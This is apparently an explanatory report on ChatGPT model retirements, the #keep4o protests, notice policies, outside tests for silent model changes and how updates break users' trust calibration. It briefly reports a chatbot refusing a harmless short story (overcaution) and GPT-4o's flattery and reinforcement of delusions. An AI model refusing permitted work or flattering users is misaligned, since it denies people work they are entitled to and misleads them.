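Saved ChatGPT conversations continue with a successor after their original model is retired, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who reopens a conversation from 2025 still sees GPT-4o's replies, but a different model reads them and writes the next one. Custom GPTs, which users set up with their own instructions, also move automatically. A teacher who built one to comment on essays keeps its name and instructions, but a model she has never tested now follows them. The successors on OpenAI's page, GPT-5.3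 Instant and GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, weeks after GPT-4o was retired, so an old conversation has probably changed models more than once.

Users then have to relearn how to phrase requests, what the model refuses and which mistakes it tends to make. Old adjustments can backfire. If the teacher had told GPT-4o to praise less, the same instruction might make a more reserved successor sound harsh.

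### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-5 became available to all users on August 7, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Willison pointed out that there was no deprecation period. Personal accounts lost the older models once they had GPT-5.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Released GPT-4o | Users in general, as the default model |
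| August 7, 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5 | Few people |
| August 8 to 12, 2025 | Brought it back | Paying users |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced its retirement | Paying users |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed it | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs only |
| April 3, 2026 | Ended that exception | Nobody |

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default, longer than any other model except the original one. OpenAI updated it at least six times in that time and withdrew one update because it made the model too flattering, so people who wanted GPT-4o back did not all have the same version in mind.

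When Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. On August 12 he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that by then the model was back in the menu by default for every paying tier, from the $20 Plus plan upward.

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from its supporters had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

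The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI appears to have counted all users, although only paying ones could select the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. The model was also no longer the default, and most people stay with defaults. Even so, 0.1 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million.

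OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, but not the version people had last used in ChatGPT. Developers could reach that version only through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on February 17, 2026. According to Wu, the newest GPT-4o snapshot they could request as of August dated from November 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI can now test whether the model users missed was as good as they remember.

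GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default, left ChatGPT's ordinary plans on the same day as GPT-4o, after six months. GPT-5.1 followed in March, about four months after its release. OpenAI has since given more notice for some older models, announcing on May 28, 2026, that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90.

### What the protesters wrote

People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of statement it contained.

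About 13 percent of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work. Their writers had learned the model's quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built routines around its answers. When it disappeared, they lost the benefit of that work. One creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business. About 27 percent of the posts described an emotional bond. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Six percent of posts described both, so only about a third of the sample described either.

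Lai also argues that taking away the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. To test this, Lai used a program to score how strongly each post described losing a choice and to check whether it used the language of rights and consent. Lai describes the two as associated in the methods section but calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" in the abstract. The weaker claim is safer, since someone angry about losing a choice is likely to write about rights anyway.

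Wu followed the protest for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 contained enough text to interpret, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted them by main theme. The largest theme, with 15.3 percent of posts, was how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust the company, rather than the chatbot's answers. Experiences with GPT-4o followed with 14.9 percent, while only 2.3 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives.

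People campaigning for GPT-4o made a specific demand in about 27,600 posts. In 46 percent of these, they asked OpenAI to account for its actions, for example by disclosing and explaining major changes. In 42 percent, they asked it to restore or keep the model. They asked for compensation or other redress in only 1 percent.

The order of such close categories is uncertain. Wu has so far checked only how the program sorted people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o, using 200 posts and one human reader. For the six main reasons, the reader's agreement with the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wu has not checked the themes and demands this way, and almost 23 percent of the posts fitted none of the eight themes.

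*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, and found expressions of emotional attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito chose those two days to avoid the undocumented changes OpenAI later made to GPT-5, believing the system was still stable then. But its router had broken down on launch day, so some of the early complaints were about a faulty GPT-5.

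None of these studies can show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. People who liked GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to write #keep4o. Wu's 6,270 accounts are about one for every 80,000 people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, and they published almost ten posts each on average. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts. People on social media write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. The posts are good evidence that some users had come to rely on one model for work or companionship, and of what those users asked for.

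### Whether the successors had less empathy

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations, each containing ten messages from an imaginary user, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six aspects of psychological safety.

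| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores were nearly identical, and chance could explain the small differences (p = 0.115). Chance cannot easily explain the changes in the other two rows. GPT-5-mini recognized danger more reliably than GPT-4o but gave more advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional.

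The averages hid the largest differences. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm confides in the chatbot. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people nevertheless missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more. Users would remember a few exceptionally moving ones, while steady competence would seem mechanical. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and it inspired no comparable campaign. The researchers suggest this is because ChatGPT's ordinary users rarely talked to o4-mini. Their study had no human participants, so their explanation remains a guess.

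The study also doesn't show that the protesters were mistaken. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, which left little room for differences. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The researchers used the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved very differently there than on the website. Users may also have meant something else by empathy, such as playfulness or a willingness to agree. In those earlier API tests, GPT-5 showed far less flattery and reinforcement of delusions than GPT-4o, and some people may have experienced that improvement as coldness.

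### When a companion changes

Changes to companion chatbots had already provoked similar reactions. Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner, abruptly stopped erotic role-play in February 2023 after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and some felt that their companion had rejected them.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School that compared this update with the arrival of GPT-5. De Freitas and colleagues collected 54,861 posts on the Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by tone and main emotion, and noted whether it mentioned loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT.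 Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else.

This design gives better evidence of an update's effect than the #keep4o studies can, because it includes posts from before the change and doesn't select people by their support for a campaign. It still measures the mood of a forum rather than of all users. If contented people stopped posting and angry newcomers arrived, the share of negative posts would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are more likely than others to be heavy users.

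About 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". For ChatGPT, the share was about 15 percent. Such words are not diagnoses. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't establish psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

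Lai summarizes earlier research by Banks on how users responded when the companion app Soulmate closed. Those who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as bound to the app mourned it as dead. People who rely on a chatbot for work face a similar question about whether their prompts and habits will carry over to another model.

### Notice periods and preserved weights

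Longer notice lets people do more of this work before the old model disappears. A museum editor, for example, might use a chatbot to shorten ten exhibit labels a week, and its successor might distort one label in twenty in a way she would recognize. If she tries each label on both models, 15 days' notice gives her about 21 labels and a 34 percent chance of not seeing the fault before the old model goes. With 30 days' notice the chance falls to 11 percent, and with 90 days' notice to about 0.1 percent.

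Developers get the longest promised notice periods. Facchini examined the documentation of five model makers and one host, Together AI, on October 29, 2026. For generally available models, the stated periods ranged from no notice to six months.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice for a model in Facchini's tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
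| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available, with no retirement before September 1, 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | A removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the company gave half the notice it had promised. Mistral announced on February 27, 2026, that it would retire mistral-large-2411 on May 31. OpenAI announced on October 14 that gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Google, which promises no notice period for stable models, gave slightly more notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash than either company did. Two cases are too few to show how often companies fall short of their promises.

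The promises are also not binding. Facchini found no clause in any company's contract that guarantees a particular model will stay available or unchanged. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation, but its commercial terms let it end the service on 30 days' notice. Outside events can override a policy, as they did when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic has also committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, which makes it possible to study or revive a model after it is retired. But the commitment doesn't give users access to retired models, and a researcher checking an old review of Claude would also need the system prompt, filters and serving software used at the time.

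### Cost, safety and the value of an old model

eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the costs of keeping many models in one product, including user support, testing, safety monitoring and computing capacity. These costs can be high. In August 2025, Altman said that only subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could use GPT-4.5 because it "costs a lot of GPUs." In GPT-4o's case the savings are less clear. OpenAI continued to offer versions of the model through the API, so removing it from ChatGPT did not free the company from running it.

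Safety is a stronger argument for retirement, because GPT-4o was worse at recognizing people in danger and more prone to reinforce delusions. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o in August 2025. Naito favors running the old and new models side by side for a period, but also warns that keeping a model with known flaws can put users at risk. However, OpenAI did not mention safety among its reasons for retiring GPT-4o in January 2026, and developers could still build emotional-support apps on the model through the API.

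The strongest argument on the users' side is Wu's point that an update can raise average performance while disrupting some established uses, and that the people affected have no say in the decision. Larger customers get more help adapting. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these customers can switch on some older models for a limited time. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, individual subscribers had 15 days, while business customers had about nine weeks to replace it in their custom GPTs.

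A longer overlap would help someone like the museum editor, who can test a successor against known work. It may do less for people who see no substitute for the old model. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had been available alongside GPT-4o for two months, and OpenAI had announced the removal in advance. Wu's count of #keep4o posts still peaked that month, higher than in August, when the model disappeared overnight.

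## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

When a provider changes a chatbot without changing its name, outsiders may have only its answers to go on. One odd answer is weak evidence of a change, because Nicholson found that identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero. A tester has to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary, then check whether the difference between two dates is clearly larger.

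### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions on two dates and compare the scores. Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford University, argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that such a comparison also needs a null test. In this test, the same unchanged model answers all the questions twice, so any gap between the scores is noise.

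Kaplan tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with retrained versions of both. One set of 180 questions measured whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or access than its task requires. Across 40 versions, two rounds of testing on the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant for two of the 40, the number of false alarms expected by chance at the 5 percent level. A 3-point drop between spring and autumn on a test like this would therefore be little reason to suspect an update.

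Running the questions twice in one sitting can still understate the noise. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A tester should repeat the questions on several ordinary days before treating any score as a baseline. With a commercial model, even this cannot fully isolate the noise, since the provider may change something between those days.

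A test must also be able to detect a real change. Kaplan created real changes by training the models on medical advice in which a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen scored within about a point of a version trained only on correct advice if it reasoned before answering, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning switched off. An outsider who tested only with reasoning on would have reported no change.

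### How many questions it takes

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of a certain kind of question correctly, and a tester wants to detect a drop to 85 percent. If the tester asks n independent questions on each of two dates, the difference between the two scores has a standard error, or typical variation due to chance, of √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / n).

Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, so they ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call the test's power. For that, the real fall must exceed the limit by another 0.84 standard errors. The total is 2.8 standard errors, the rule Kaplan uses. Setting that equal to the 5-point fall gives the number of questions:

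n = 2.8² × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The same formula gives about 60 questions for a fall to 70 percent.

| Score falls from 90 percent to | Different questions on each date | Same questions on both dates |
|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| 85 percent | 680 | 275 |
| 80 percent | 200 | 100 |
| 70 percent | 60 | 40 |

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many questions. An 80 percent chance of detecting the fall to 85 percent takes about 680 questions, and a 90 percent chance takes about 910.

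A single user rarely has a sample that large. If the bookkeeper from the first section asks five tax questions a week whose answers she can check, she needs 136 weeks to collect 680, and another 136 after the suspected change. At the pace of ChatGPT's releases, the model would be replaced long before she finished. She could notice a drop to 70 percent after about 12 weeks on each side, but even that assumes her questions are independent. If she asks about gift baskets in six different wordings, she learns roughly as much as she would by asking once. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings, which another AI model had written, and for this reason counted each group of six as one.

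Asking the same questions on both dates greatly reduces the number needed, because the second batch can't be harder than the first. Only the questions whose result flips then count as evidence. The last column of the table assumes that 2 percent of questions flip from wrong to right, in addition to those that flip from right to wrong. Detecting the 5-point fall then takes about 275 questions instead of 680. The saving shrinks if many answers flip by chance, and it disappears if the model is equally likely to get every question right.

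A fixed set of questions reveals changes only in the subjects it covers. If the questions are public, the model's maker may also train on them, which could explain part of GPT-4's gain on the British medical questions.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

Marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it, but comparing answers word for word is too strict. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same open-weight models. The outputs never matched exactly, even though the software always chose the most likely token. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. The models usually named their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 percent of direct questions about size or precision.

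The test that Gao and colleagues used on hosts of Meta's Llama models lies between these extremes. It can also detect changes over time if the tester saves answers and compares them with later ones.

The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt on each date. The software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token or character. It averages these counts separately for pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and pairs with one of each. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one.

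Suppose, to simplify, that two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new ones in 14, and an old and a new one in 9. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, so the result is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the model had not changed and every kind of pair averaged 12 matches, the result would be zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the software randomly splits all the answers into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If only ten of the thousand random splits give 8 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

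In trials with known alterations, such as weights stored at four or eight bits or a hidden watermark, the test's median detection rate was 77 percent. It detected a swap to an unrelated model every time, and a swap within the Llama family about three times in four. It also detected retraining on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In 2024 an audit cost less than a dollar.

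Cai and colleagues got less encouraging results with the same test. On smaller models, it detected an eight-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance when only one answer in five came from the eight-bit copy. Such a mix is realistic, since Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected at most 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour. The researchers also warn that harmless differences in serving software can trigger the test.

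*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test by Zhu and colleagues. The tester collects one answer from the service and about 100 from a copy of the model on their own computer. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is as likely to rank high as low among the copy's answers. The tester needs the model's weights, so testers can't use this method on GPT or Claude.

### Tracking the probability of one word

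Some APIs return, along with the answer, the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. These probabilities can reveal a change long before the wording does. Training a model on one subject alters nearly all its weights and so affects its answers on others. A retrained model may still pick the same word, but with the word's probability down from 50 to 45 percent.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. They record the logarithms of the candidate tokens' probabilities (log probabilities) and repeat the request because these values fluctuate slightly. If three candidate tokens averaged −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 in May and −0.80, −1.05 and −3.40 in June, the differences would be 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, or about 0.22 on average. Shuffling the replies between May and June,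 as in the test of whole answers, shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, some barely different from the original. The method could detect a model after a single step of further training on one conversation.

Only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities. Anthropic's API did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the visible text.

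The method relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are nearly tied, so that rounding differences make repeated requests return a mixture of the two even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model is usually enough to break the tie, and the model then returns the same word every time. To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each and keep those that get different replies. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to record a reference. To check for a change later, they send five of these prompts three times each.

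If a model has not changed and the two possible replies to each prompt are equally likely, all three replies to one prompt will agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. Agreement on all five prompts would happen only about once in a thousand checks.

The table compares the methods when a tester sends one round of requests every hour for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices. The accuracy figure is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

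| What the tester sends every hour | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions, marked right or wrong | $332 | 0.88 |
| 25 prompts, whole answers compared | $146 | 0.67 |
| One letter, with word probabilities returned | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Five nearly tied prompts, three times each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first three rows come from the 2025 paper, and each comparison pools ten rounds from each side. The last row comes from the 2026 paper, which covered more models and a wider range of alterations. Comparing whole answers at temperature zero reached 0.88 there and cost $67 a year. The people who developed the two cheap methods also built the benchmark, and they filled it with small alterations. A test that is poor at detecting one training step may be good enough for someone who cares only about changes that users would notice.

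### Changes found in the wild

The 2025 team also checked 189 commercial API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The team monitored that snapshot from June to December 2025, months before Liu suspected a silent update to it.

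The researchers had no way to confirm the changes. They asked some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if it stood out from an endpoint's usual variation by at least 12 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller changes.

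The 2026 team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog independently confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is good evidence that the method works, though such a swap is about the easiest change to detect. The team monitored mostly cheap models, and in a broader search it found usable prompts for about 78 percent of endpoints. It could not test two others because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first word the model produced.

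An alarm from either method doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, or whether the provider retrained it or just moved it to other chips. A provider could also recognize a one-letter request and answer it from a saved copy. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Whatever the reason for the rule, it makes such checks more expensive on OpenRouter.

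Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to outsiders reliably catches a provider determined to hide a model substitution. They see more promise in secure chips that can certify which program and weights they are running. In their trial, running a model this way reduced the output of a server handling 64 requests at once by less than 3 percent. But the provider has to install the system and let outsiders check the certificates.

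These tests monitor APIs, so they can miss changes to the chatbots ordinary users talk to. OpenAI could rewrite the ChatGPT app's system prompt without changing any API endpoint.

### Public quality trackers

Public trackers repeat a quality test and publish the scores, so users don't have to run the test themselves. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that runs Anthropic's programming tool every day on tasks chosen because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Its creators, who have no ties to the model makers, started it after Anthropic explained three faults from 2025.

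If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the tool solves about 55 percent, chance alone can move the daily score by 14 points in either direction. Pooling a week's 350 tasks reduces that to about 5 points, but comparing two weeks will usually detect only a fall of 10 points or more. The word limits that Anthropic removed from Claude Code in April 2026 had lowered scores on one of the company's tests by 3 percent, so a tracker of this size would probably have missed them.

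Running the actual tool exposes faults in the software around the model that testing the API would miss. But this tracker always uses the latest release and the newest model, so its scores mix announced updates with silent ones. It also covers only one way of working. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning appeared in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an automated run that never pauses would not have triggered it.

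Cost is another problem. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day on a set of standard tasks, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. They suggest using the cheap methods first and running a thorough test only when one of them signals a possible change. Testers may also need a provider's consent, since the terms of six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or might be read that way.

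### Complaints as evidence

A large wave of user complaints covers far more uses than any tracker, and some waves have proved accurate. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and Claude's faults that summer before either company had explained them. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March but did not publish its explanation until April 23. Anthropic wrote that at first the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had canceled their subscriptions by then, that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

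These cases don't show how often complaints are right. Unfounded complaints rarely lead to a published investigation, and complaints can rise for reasons unrelated to the model. Users expect more as the novelty wears off, and the same kind of request becomes harder as a programmer's project grows. Users may also misread a change in the display. In reply to one user's detailed analysis, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny wrote that a new setting hid Claude's thinking from the screen without affecting the thinking itself. Someone who judged effort by the visible text would have concluded that Claude was thinking less.

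Complaints are more useful when they describe a specific symptom that others can check. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported that the chatbot had begun to swear when the user had not. Some of the writer's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had seen the same thing. OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat that month, so a real change is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove the retuning caused the swearing. A user with a saved chat history could search it to see when swear words first appeared.

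The complaints about Claude in July 2026 are harder to judge. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, wrote that the chatbot had become preachy and suspicious, and had refused to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. In a poll with the article, 36 percent of 168 votes agreed that Claude pushed back too hard, 14 percent reported a problem once or twice, and 39 percent reported none. Nobody had asked the same question in May, and people annoyed with Claude were probably more likely to open the article and vote.

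Grush also repeated the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, and Claude wrote the story without objecting. This small null test shows that the model's refusals varied between attempts, but not that they had become more common. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards after the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 in June. But the new classifier Anthropic announced was for Fable 5, and Grush had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 had only just come out, so some users were comparing a new model with an old one.

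Grush may still have been right. If Claude had gone from refusing 10 percent of sensitive but harmless requests to refusing 30 percent, about 60 such requests from before the change and 60 from after it would probably have been enough to show the increase.

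## How an update breaks a user's sense of when to trust

Someone who uses a chatbot for months learns which kinds of questions it gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong. The bookkeeper from the first section might find that ChatGPT handles ordinary sales-tax rates well but makes mistakes about shipping charges. She then checks every answer about shipping and passes the rest on unchecked. This works better than relying on a general opinion of the chatbot, because she spends her time on the answers that need checking. But it works only as long as ChatGPT keeps making mistakes on the same topics. If an update fixes the shipping answers but makes those about gift baskets worse, she will let more mistakes through, even if ChatGPT is right as often as before or more often.

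### A more accurate AI and a worse result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers decided whether objects on a simulated production line were defective. For each object, they could accept an AI's recommendation or do the work themselves. The AI's errors depended on features of the objects, so the workers could learn when to be careful. Partway through, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one.

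The workers and the AI together did better than before when the new AI failed only on objects the old one had also got wrong. They did worse when it made mistakes on objects the old one had got right, even though the AI itself had improved. The workers kept accepting its advice in cases where it used to be reliable.

Bansal and colleagues call the first kind of update compatible with the user's experience. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates.

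The production line was much simpler than a chatbot conversation, with one kind of question and a pattern of errors that people could learn in a single sitting. Chatbot users may know their chatbot's weak spots less precisely, so an update would invalidate less of what they know.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of tested questions that are negative flips. The paper studies programs that recognize what is in a photo, but the definition suits any test with right and wrong answers.

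Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot each answer 90 of the bookkeeper's 100 questions correctly, and five of the questions they get wrong are the same. She knows exactly which ten questions the old version gets wrong, and she checks only those answers.

| Questions | Old version | New version | Does she check? | What she passes on after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Right | Right | No | Right answers |
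| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Right answers, because she corrects them |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Yes | Right answers, though she checked for nothing |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | No | Wrong answers |

The negative flip rate is 5 percent, and the compatibility score is 85 out of 90, or 94 percent. The chatbot is as accurate as it was before the update, but she now catches only five of its ten errors instead of all ten, and the other five reach her clients.

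A more accurate update could do her the same harm. If the new version answered 95 questions correctly but its five errors were all new, she would again pass on five wrong answers where she used to pass on none. A colleague who never checks anything would benefit from that update, passing on five wrong answers instead of ten. For someone who knows the old weak spots perfectly, the share of questions on which a wrong answer gets through equals the negative flip rate, whatever happens to average accuracy.

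Her own checks would also mislead her. Before the update, all ten answers she checked were wrong. In the table's example, only five of the ten are wrong afterwards, so she has good reason to think the chatbot has improved and may start checking less. To find the new errors, she would have to check some answers she trusts. If she checked ten of the other 90 at random, she would have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one of the five new errors.

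Even a small update can cause many flips, because training depends partly on chance. In one of Yan and colleagues' comparisons, two image models of the same type, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3 percent accuracy but disagreed on 10.4 percent of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 percent with no gain in accuracy.

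### Flips in language models

Researchers have since counted flips in language models, mostly without involving users. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained successive versions of open-weight models on the same tasks and compared their answers.

| Update | Task | Accuracy (percent) | Negative flips (percent of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | Choosing the most plausible continuation of a text | 72.7 → 72.9 | 10.3 |
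| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | Common sense about physical objects | 74.9 → 74.8 | 11.6 |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | Choosing the most plausible continuation of a text | 69.8 → 78.0 | 3.1 |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | School mathematics | 30.0 → 48.2 | 5.9 |

On the first task, accuracy stayed about the same after the switch to Llama 2, but about one answer in ten went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more negative flips (right answers that became wrong) when the two versions were closer in accuracy. So an update that barely changes a benchmark score can be the most disruptive kind for a regular user.

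They also argue that replacing one wrong answer with another matters, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes. If a chatbot always gives last year's tax rate, the bookkeeper can correct it at a glance. She is worse off if it starts giving the neighboring state's rate, although both answers would count as wrong on a test.

Updates to commercial models can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompt across model versions to grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. After the update from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, the model agreed with the humans more often, but 5.7 percent of the grades went from right to wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3 percent did. Some of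 these changes may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times and got nearly the same averages, but they don't report how many individual grades changed between the repeats.

The flip rate was highest, at 28.0 percent, in the switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe this as the share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades that GPT-5 Mini got wrong, but it must be a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right 56 to 60 percent of the time, so losing 28 percent of its correct grades would have lowered the score by only about 16 points, and the score fell by more than 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore got almost half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

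The same switch raised accuracy with a different prompt, which had the model work through a list of questions about each passage. Accuracy rose from 39 to 45 percent on one set of passages and from 50 to 51 percent on the other. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the effect of an update depends on how people ask, so the same update can help one user of a chatbot and hurt another.

### Can a user guess which answers will flip?

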